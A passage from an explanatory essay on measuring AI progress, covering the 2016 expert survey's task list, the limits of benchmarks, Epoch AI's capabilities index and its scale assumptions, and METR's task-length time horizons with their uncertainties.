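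Other disagreements came from a lack of proper tests. One reader counted translation as met after trying ChatGPT a few times, while Levermore counted it as unmet after three bilingual acquaintances told him they translated better than AI. For transcription, he relied on OpenAI's report that its speech-recognition model Whisper came close to professional transcribers. The 2016 wording included background noise and varied accents, and a reader who tried Whisper on such a recording thought it did worse than a typical person.

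The school history essay came closer to a real test. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* at LessWrong, another forum, reported sending a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9. That is a good pass, but not the high grade that the task requires. Levermore thought that GPT-4, released just after his cut-off date, probably met the standard.

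He also counted only what laboratories had shown in public, which is stricter than the original question of what they could build within a year. The researchers had given a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, within six years. Levermore marked this as unmet and thought the main reason was that no laboratory had seriously tried. He also marked mastering all the Atari games as unmet, but *Atari early*, an essay on that item alone, concludes that a well-resourced laboratory could more likely than not have done it. A score on the list therefore depends partly on what laboratories found worth attempting.

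Researchers in later surveys seem to have set a higher bar than Levermore for counting a task as done. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about all the 2016 tasks again, including any that might have been considered done. For 15 of the 18 tasks compared with 2016, the forecast date had moved later. Respondents were still giving future dates for writing simple Python programs. This is only weak evidence against Levermore's verdicts, because the analysis fits each person's answers with a gamma distribution, which allows only waiting times above zero. The combined forecast is therefore always in the future, even for a task that a system did the year before.

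### From the whole field to a single model

The field as a whole accomplished the ten tasks, using several systems. A language model can do about half of them, namely answering the three kinds of question, writing simple Python and, if one accepts the verdict, explaining moves. The others relied on separate programs, such as Whisper for speech and dedicated poker players for poker. The best single system of early 2023 therefore scored roughly five out of ten. A system of 2016 would have scored about zero, but this difference is little evidence of progress by itself, because the survey was about tasks that AI could not yet do.

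Levermore's verdicts end in February 2023, so they don't cover any model from 2026. Such a model could attempt more of the list than ChatGPT could then. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, already gave GPT-5 points for vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had none. Some of the verdicts would probably also be different now. Levermore marked the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, as unmet. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, in which one author grades predictions about the year, several AI systems got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. This makes success on the Putnam likely but doesn't demonstrate it, because the two competitions are different.

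Some tasks on the list would remain out of reach or impossible to judge. Folding laundry, assembling Lego and running five kilometres through a city require a robot body, so a model tested on its own can do at most 29 of the 32 tasks. About ten others restrict how the system learns. One requires it to beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played, and another to recognise an object after seeing a single labelled picture. Nobody can check whether a model trained on a large part of the web meets such a condition unless its developer opens the training data to inspection.

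A fair score for 2026 would need one named model in one fixed harness, several judges who agree on the wording before they see any results, and an actual attempt at each task. The score would still reflect what interested researchers in 2016, when a quarter of the list was about games.

### Why benchmarks are not a sample of tasks

Benchmark tasks are not a random sample of the tasks that people do, or of any other larger set, so results on them can't be generalized the way a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters can be generalized to millions. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how tasks were chosen for GLUE, an influential set of English-language tests from 2018. GLUE's designers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues. They kept eight or nine after dropping some for licensing problems, some for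 complicated formats and some for "insufficient headroom", which means that existing models already did too well on them.

Dropping tasks because they leave little room for improvement delays saturation, but it also makes progress look larger than it would on a fair sample. If the best current model can do 700 of 1,000 tasks, and a designer builds a benchmark from 100 of the other 300, that model scores zero. If the next model can do 800 of the 1,000, the share of all tasks done rises from 70% to 80%, but the benchmark score rises from zero to about 33%.

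The effort of marking answers also limits the choice of tasks. A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer instantly, but a person has to read a legal brief or live with a kitchen design to judge it. The SuperGLUE paper notes that every task in GLUE, the benchmark it succeeded, asked the system to classify a sentence or a pair of sentences. Work that takes days, has no single right answer or depends on other people is difficult to turn into a test that a computer can mark.

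The material also comes from what is easy to collect. ImageNet's categories came from an English dictionary database built for another purpose. Raji and colleagues cite a finding that 45% of ImageNet's images in 2011 came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. An average over such tasks can mislead even when every score is correct. Raji and colleagues also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises into species but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

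### Whether any benchmark can stand for general ability

Raji and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can measure general ability, even within one field such as vision or language. They compare benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues argue that a score can show general language understanding only if a theory of that ability guided the choice of tasks. They find instead "samples of convenience", built from whatever the designers had to hand. GLUE left out most of pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on the situation, and it mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of a language carries over from one text to another, but no dataset can cover all knowledge of the world. Every dataset also reflects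 the time, place and views of the people who made it. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks does not help. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing errors or changing one feature of a question at a time.

The strongest reply to Raji and colleagues is that comparing two systems requires much less than measuring general ability. If one system does better than another on nearly every task anyone proposes, almost any selection of tasks will rank them the same way. If a committee picked 100 tasks from school exams, office work and board games, a language model of 2026 would beat AlphaGo on all of them except Go, and replacing half the tasks would not change the ranking. Raji and colleagues' argument is much stronger against claims about the size of the difference, and against rankings of two models from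 the same year, where a different choice of tasks could easily reverse the order.

Another possible reply is that a test can provide evidence of abilities it does not directly test. A driving test covers a few streets, but examiners still learn something about how the candidate will drive elsewhere. Scores on benchmarks by different designers tend to rise together, which suggests that the benchmarks partly measure a shared ability broader than any one of them covers. But most of these benchmarks consist of short written tasks that are easy to mark, so the shared ability may be skill at tasks of that type. Testing the reply requires using benchmark scores to predict results on very different work.

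### How quickly benchmarks wear out

The contests behind the older benchmarks lasted for years. PASCAL VOC, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, ran from 2005 to 2012, and the ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. The language benchmark GLUE appeared in 2018, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE. These dates give only a rough comparison of how long each benchmark stayed useful, because a contest can end for reasons other than saturation.

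Akhtar and colleagues' 2026 study suggests that early saturation is now common, since benchmarks less than two years old were saturated only somewhat less often than those more than five years old. If benchmarks became saturated slowly and steadily, the gap would probably be wider. But the study included only 60 benchmarks, so a few cases could noticeably change the comparison. Some older saturated tests may also have been left out because they had already fallen out of use.

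Benchmarks are harder to link when they are replaced quickly. If each benchmark can distinguish the best models from one another for about two years, covering a decade takes at least five benchmarks and four links between them, and each link adds error.

Writing new questions every year does not prevent saturation. The Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each summer, and hundreds of pupils sit the same paper as the machines, which provides a human standard for comparison. Since AI scored full marks in 2026, the Olympiad can no longer show whether the next model is better. *Hurtling through 2026* judged another of the year's predictions to be clearly unmet. The task was to turn a one-paragraph instruction into an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play, as good as one of the author's favourites. Marking 100 such games would take a judge at least 1,000 hours, so benchmark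 designers have little reason to set the task, even though it still separates today's models from what people can do.

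## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, so the record of AI progress consists of many short series of scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines them by placing all models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method draws on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together.

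### From a table full of gaps to one scale

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started from a table with 179 models as rows and 38 benchmarks as columns. Only 1,324 of its 6,802 cells held a score, so about four in five were empty. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, and others from outside sources that mostly did not use the same harness for every model. (Anthropic has an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary.)

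One equation predicts every score in the table:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, or how sharply the score rises with capability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. As capability rises further, the expected score approaches 100% but never reaches it.

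Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their discriminations differ.

| | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

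ARC-AGI separates models well if their capability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but models far above that level all score near 100%, and models far below it all score near zero. WeirdML separates models less sharply, but over a much wider range of capability.

Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so the analyst has to estimate all of them at once from the scores. Suppose, for example, that both tests have a discrimination of 1 and that the old test has a difficulty of 0. Model J took only the old test and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. Model K scored 88% on the old test, which puts its capability at 2. K scored 27% on a new test, so the new test's difficulty must be one unit above K's capability, at 3. Model L took only the new test and scored 73%, which puts its capability one unit above that test's difficulty, at 4. J and L never took the same test, but the scale now places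 them four units apart. The predicted values for the two missing scores are 98% for L on the old test and 5% for J on the new one.

Benchmarks differ in discrimination, which is how sharply they separate models. Scores from one model tested on two benchmarks aren't enough to estimate both discrimination and difficulty, so the method needs many models tested on several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had about five scores for every number they estimated. The estimates are weakest for the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates how hard these benchmarks are.

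Ho and colleagues chose the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise near the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points when that score is 50%, they differ by 6 when it is 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

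Neither version uses release dates or training compute. The equation would work equally well if newer models were worse, so the upward trend in the index comes from the scores.

The method also treats each benchmark as a single item, even MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions. If MMLU's designers had published it as two benchmarks of similar difficulty, the same answers from the same models would have had roughly twice the influence on the index.

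### The arbitrary zero and unit

The scores do not determine the zero of the scale or the size of its unit, so the analyst has to set both by convention. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations also changes no prediction.

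Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the old scale and 15% higher on the new one. Neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is, because both depend on an arbitrary choice of where to put zero.

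Differences between models' scores are more stable. Rescaling the 2025 results so that these two models score 130 and 150 puts GPT-4 at about 125 and o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, at about 141. Epoch AI's current values are 126.2 and 142.7, even though it has since changed its fitting method and added data.

### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

Epoch AI publishes the scores of the models that set records. The table below gives some of them, each with a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true score if the statistical model is right.

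| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
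| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The series stops short of the newest models, such as the one that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their values by convention. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two, and the intervals are usually wider for models that score further from them. The interval for o1 is less than 3 points wide, while GPT-4's is more than 9. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023 with a score of 54, has an interval 39 points wide.

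That GPT-4 ranks below Claude Fable 5 is beyond reasonable doubt on this scale, since 29 points separate their intervals. Many of the records in between are less certain. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and their intervals almost coincide. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, longer than any model since, but the model that ended its lead, Claude 3 Opus, was ahead by only 0.3 points. (Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie. Two models tested on the same benchmarks share some of the same errors, so the difference between them can be more certain than either score.)

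Scores also change after publication, because they are all estimated together and each new result changes the others. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in this series and 154.0 in another of Epoch AI's tables.

The choice of benchmarks affects the estimated rate of progress only moderately, at least within the set that Ho and colleagues collected. They refitted their statistical model 100 times, leaving out benchmarks at random. In 95% of the runs, the estimated yearly rise in the best models' scores was between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their original scale, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This test cannot detect a bias that all the benchmarks share, such as an overrepresentation of tasks that a computer can mark.

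### How far one number can describe a model

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a single common factor, which he called *g*. When people take a battery of tests, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in their scores.

AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on one mathematics test predicts its rank in another field almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

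Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations even between benchmarks that rank current models differently. Vocabulary and long jump scores would also correlate among children aged six to sixteen, because older children do better at both. That correlation would be little evidence that children with large vocabularies jump further than their classmates.

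Greg Burnham, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis to look for a common factor in benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model scores high on it by doing well on most benchmarks. Apart from one borderline case, the later sums captured no more variation than those found in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks.

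The estimate of one half for what the models share may be too high or too low. Noise in the scores would lower it. The method also requires a complete table, so Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases, which could raise the estimate by making the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

The borderline component gave high weights to agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps, for example by operating a computer. It gave negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

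Ho and colleagues found related exceptions by comparing predicted scores with actual ones. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixes to real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. These differences fit what is publicly known about the companies' priorities, but they come from a few models.

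Burnham describes two explanations for the large common factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs success at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be a new benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell what would be unusual for a model.

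### Ranking alike without being general

A common factor describes differences between models. Generality concerns how evenly one model's successes are spread over different tasks, and the two can come apart completely. Here are three imaginary models:

| | Writing | Code | Pictures | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

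All four tests rank the models in the same order, and one factor explains all the differences between the models' scores. But each model specializes in writing and fails at almost everything else, and Model 3 is the most uneven in absolute terms. Conversely, if three models scored between 88% and 92% on every test, in a different order each time, there would be no common factor, even though each model would perform about equally well on every test.

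A strong common factor therefore justifies summarising benchmark results in one number, but it does not show that today's models are general, or that they are more general than AlphaGo. The factor also depends on which systems the analyst includes. Language models are built and trained in similar ways, and adding a few hundred programs that each play one game would weaken the correlations between benchmarks without changing any language model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

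Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These scores compare a model with other models, so they don't directly measure how general it is. A mathematics score of 160 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. A model with equal scores in every field therefore has the mix of strengths and weaknesses typical of AI models, and could still be much better in some fields than in others.

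### Four axes and a human baseline

People and AI models do not fit on a single capability axis. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse pattern, so any ranking of people against those models contradicts one of the two benchmarks.

In August 2026 another group of researchers tried to solve this by extending the ECI from one ability to four. In their version, the expected score is

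g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing (0.25 on a test with four options), each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is the weight that the benchmark gives to that ability, and d is the difficulty. Because the equation adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also entered human groups as test-takers, ranging from average people to committees of experts.

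They named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended most on each.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics puzzles | probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, chemistry and biology questions | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and freelance tasks | about level with skilled non-specialists |
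| Legacy question answering | older reading and common-sense tests | unknown, as nobody had tested recent models on them |

The four-axis version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a one-axis version does. It also means there is no single answer to whether the best models are above human level. The clearest result is that every model since 2023 was above the human groups on the science axis, but the researchers attribute this to how much those benchmarks reward broad recall. The questions cover many fields, and a specialist knows only one.

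This method relies more heavily on assumptions than the ECI does. Only 6% of the table contained scores, and without further constraints repeated runs arrived at different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required that experts be at least as good as non-specialists at everything. They also nudged the fit toward placing each new model in a family above its predecessor, more strongly after a longer gap. Where scores are scarce, some of the upward trend therefore comes from this assumption, which the ECI does not make. Even with these constraints, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

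### The curve that creates the intervals

Using four axes instead of one still leaves open whether the units on any axis are equal. Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless but that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. For example, when the ECI was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

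The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the equal intervals depend on an assumed link function, the curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Epoch AI uses the conventional logistic curve, but other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well, and they imply different distances between the same models.

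Three successive models might score 50%, 88% and 98% on one benchmark. To find the distances between the models, the analyst inverts the assumed curve to convert each score p into a position on the capability scale.

| Assumed curve | Position for score p | Gain from 50% to 88% | Gain from 88% to 98% | Later gain as share of earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(p / (1 − p)) | 1.99 | 1.90 | 95% |
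| Normal | Φ⁻¹(p) | 1.17 | 0.88 | 75% |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln(1 − p)) | 1.12 | 0.61 | 55% |
| Log-log | −ln(−ln p) | 1.69 | 1.84 | 109% |
| Clipped straight line | p | 0.38 | 0.10 | 26% |

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the models came out a year apart, analysts with the same three scores would reach different conclusions depending on which curve they used. The logistic curve would show nearly steady progress, the complementary log-log curve would show progress slowing by almost half, and the log-log curve would show it speeding up slightly.

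Ho and colleagues also fitted a clipped straight line to their full dataset, which assumes that a score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 0% or 100%. The line and the logistic curve fitted almost equally well, accounting for 86.8% and 86.4% of the variation in scores respectively. The data therefore gave no strong reason to prefer the logistic curve, on which the intervals depend.

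Having many benchmarks helps somewhat. Two models that score 88% and 98% on an easy test may score 30% and 60% on a harder one, where the estimated distance between them depends less on which of the usual S-shaped curves is used. But combining the tests requires assuming that the same curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. A long task in which one mistake means failure may well have a different curve from a multiple-choice exam.

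The essay also describes two ways to avoid the problem. One is to use only benchmarks with the same discrimination, so that one extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every test. In the ECI, by contrast, one point multiplies the odds by 1.23 on ARC-AGI but by only 1.08 on WeirdML. A scale built from equally discriminating benchmarks would have equal intervals for the odds of answering test questions correctly, but we would still need to justify treating success on mathematics questions as a measure of being good at mathematics. The other way is to assume only that more capable models tend to score higher. This is easier to believe, but it only lets us rank models, not measure how far apart they are.

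### What remains of the index

Where the gaps between models are large, their order does not depend on which curve is used to fit the index. A different curve could swap models with close scores, such as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, but it would not put GPT-4 above either of them.

The broad shape of the series also changes little if the scores are replaced with the models' simple ranks. The essay reports a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and ranks. Ranks still don't measure distance well, since a company could add a hundred steps to the ranking by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one.

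An ECI difference can also be translated into predicted benchmark scores. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are 36 points apart. On a benchmark as discriminating as ARC-AGI, with a difficulty halfway between the two models, GPT-4 would be predicted to score about 2% and Claude Fable 5 about 98%. If a benchmark of the same difficulty were as discriminating as WeirdML instead, the predicted scores would be about 19% and 81%. These predictions can be checked against new results.

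Some gaps between scores can be compared using only the models' ranking. The gap from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 must be larger than the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the first gap contains the second. When neither gap contains the other, the comparison is more reliable the more their sizes differ. In the example with three scores, switching between curves changed the ratio of the two gains by a factor of about four, so a gap ten times as large as another would probably remain larger under any of the curves. A gap twice as large might not. Epoch AI's claim that the top score has grown 90% faster since April 2024 compares rates that differ by a factor of 1.9, so it might not hold under a different curve.

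## Measuring capability by the length of the tasks a system completes

METR records how long skilled people need for each task and rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its unit, time, comes from outside the tests, whereas the units of the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on a curve that the analyst has to assume. Hours are equal in size and have a true zero, so they seem to offer a scale for measuring how fast AI is improving.

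*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The horizon is not the length of time the model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR combined three sets of tasks to cover models from GPT-2 to those of early 2025, and used human working time to put the tasks on one scale (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). In January 2026, METR enlarged the collection and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026).

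| Set of tasks | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Time people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps of software work) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST (longer software tasks) | 97 | 157 | about 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 7 | 5 | 8 hours or more |
| **Total** | **170** | **228** | |

METR measures the length of a task by timing one or more professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity as they do it. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody attempted the task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's advice.

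Each AI model attempts each task several times, usually eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function used in the ECI. The equation is the same as the ECI's, except that the logarithm of human time replaces the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' scores, while METR measures it by how long people take.

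For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a 15-minute task is two doublings below the horizon. The model's predicted chance of completing it is therefore σ(1.2), or about 77%.

| Human time for the task | 1 min | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 97% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

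The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. This model reaches 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes. If the curve were twice as steep, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be about 27 minutes.

METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's record of passes and failures most probable. Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR sorts them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit many times on random redraws of the families, tasks and attempts.

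### From four minutes to twelve hours

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives rounded horizons for models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the original task suite.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | about a factor of 2 either way |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | about a factor of 2 either way |
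| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | about a factor of 2 either way |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The error for earlier models is usually a factor of two, according to one of the study's main authors in a METR note on its limitations. On that basis, GPT-4's horizon is between about 2 and 8 minutes. The lowest plausible value for Opus 4.6 is nearly 40 times the highest for GPT-4, so Opus 4.6 clearly has the longer horizon, but the gap could be anywhere from five to eleven doublings.

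Small differences between neighbouring models mean very little. The METR author writes that he does not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether this jump was real or a statistical artefact. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because a task that is unusually hard for one model tends to be hard for the others too.

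The intervals widen at the top because estimating a horizon requires both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to set an upper limit on the estimate. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned on the tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

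### The same model at 50% and at 80%

A system that fails half the time is of limited use, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.5, and METR's later analysis of its modelling assumptions implies an 80% horizon for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
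|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | about 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |

Anyone who needs an 80% success rate can therefore expect it only on tasks about a tenth as long. Some work needs a rate of 98% or more, and the suite, which has 228 tasks, cannot measure horizons at that level. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

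A model's 50% and 80% horizons both come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so they are not separate measurements. If a model improves only at very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall. The two horizons therefore do not support a reading as precise as The Decoder's, which noted that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was about the same as that of older models and took this to mean that the model was better mainly at longer tasks.

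Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task of a few seconds, but models occasionally do, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. A second researcher at METR tested this by counting every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

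### How much depends on a few long tasks

Until January 2026 the suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The enlarged version has 31, and none is longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, the choice of tasks and statistical method can change a leading model's estimated horizon by hours. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under several alternatives.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
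|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

All of these are inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours but below the published estimate. The shared slope deserves particular weight because, of the methods tested, it best predicted a model's results on families of tasks left out of the fit. METR had already corrected one mistake in March 2026, a penalty on steep slopes in its software that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter of their corrected value.

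Removing the public tasks took away only about 15% of the suite. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on some problems that Opus 4.5 had mostly failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The researcher attributes the result to Opus 4.6 being especially good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. If so, the high horizon reflects real ability at a kind of task that is common among the longest in the suite.

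The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Errors of this size do not cancel out among the tasks recorded as longest. If 100 tasks all truly take eight hours, the few recorded as taking 20 hours have overstated lengths, and a model that completes them gets credit for longer work than it did.

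To correct for errors in the task lengths, a METR researcher added more random error, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated that trend back to zero error. The method is rough, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks cannot account for most of the result.

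The METR author defends the study by saying it was designed to measure the long-run trend, not the horizon of any one model. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold or threefold error is small by comparison. The horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, the horizon would still have doubled about six and a half times.

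This defence is convincing for the whole period but much less so for its final months. There are only two doublings from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and the same error would remove one of them. The author himself reports a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks in the original suite had no human timings, so a consistent error in researchers' estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

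### Who the testers were, and how METR paid them

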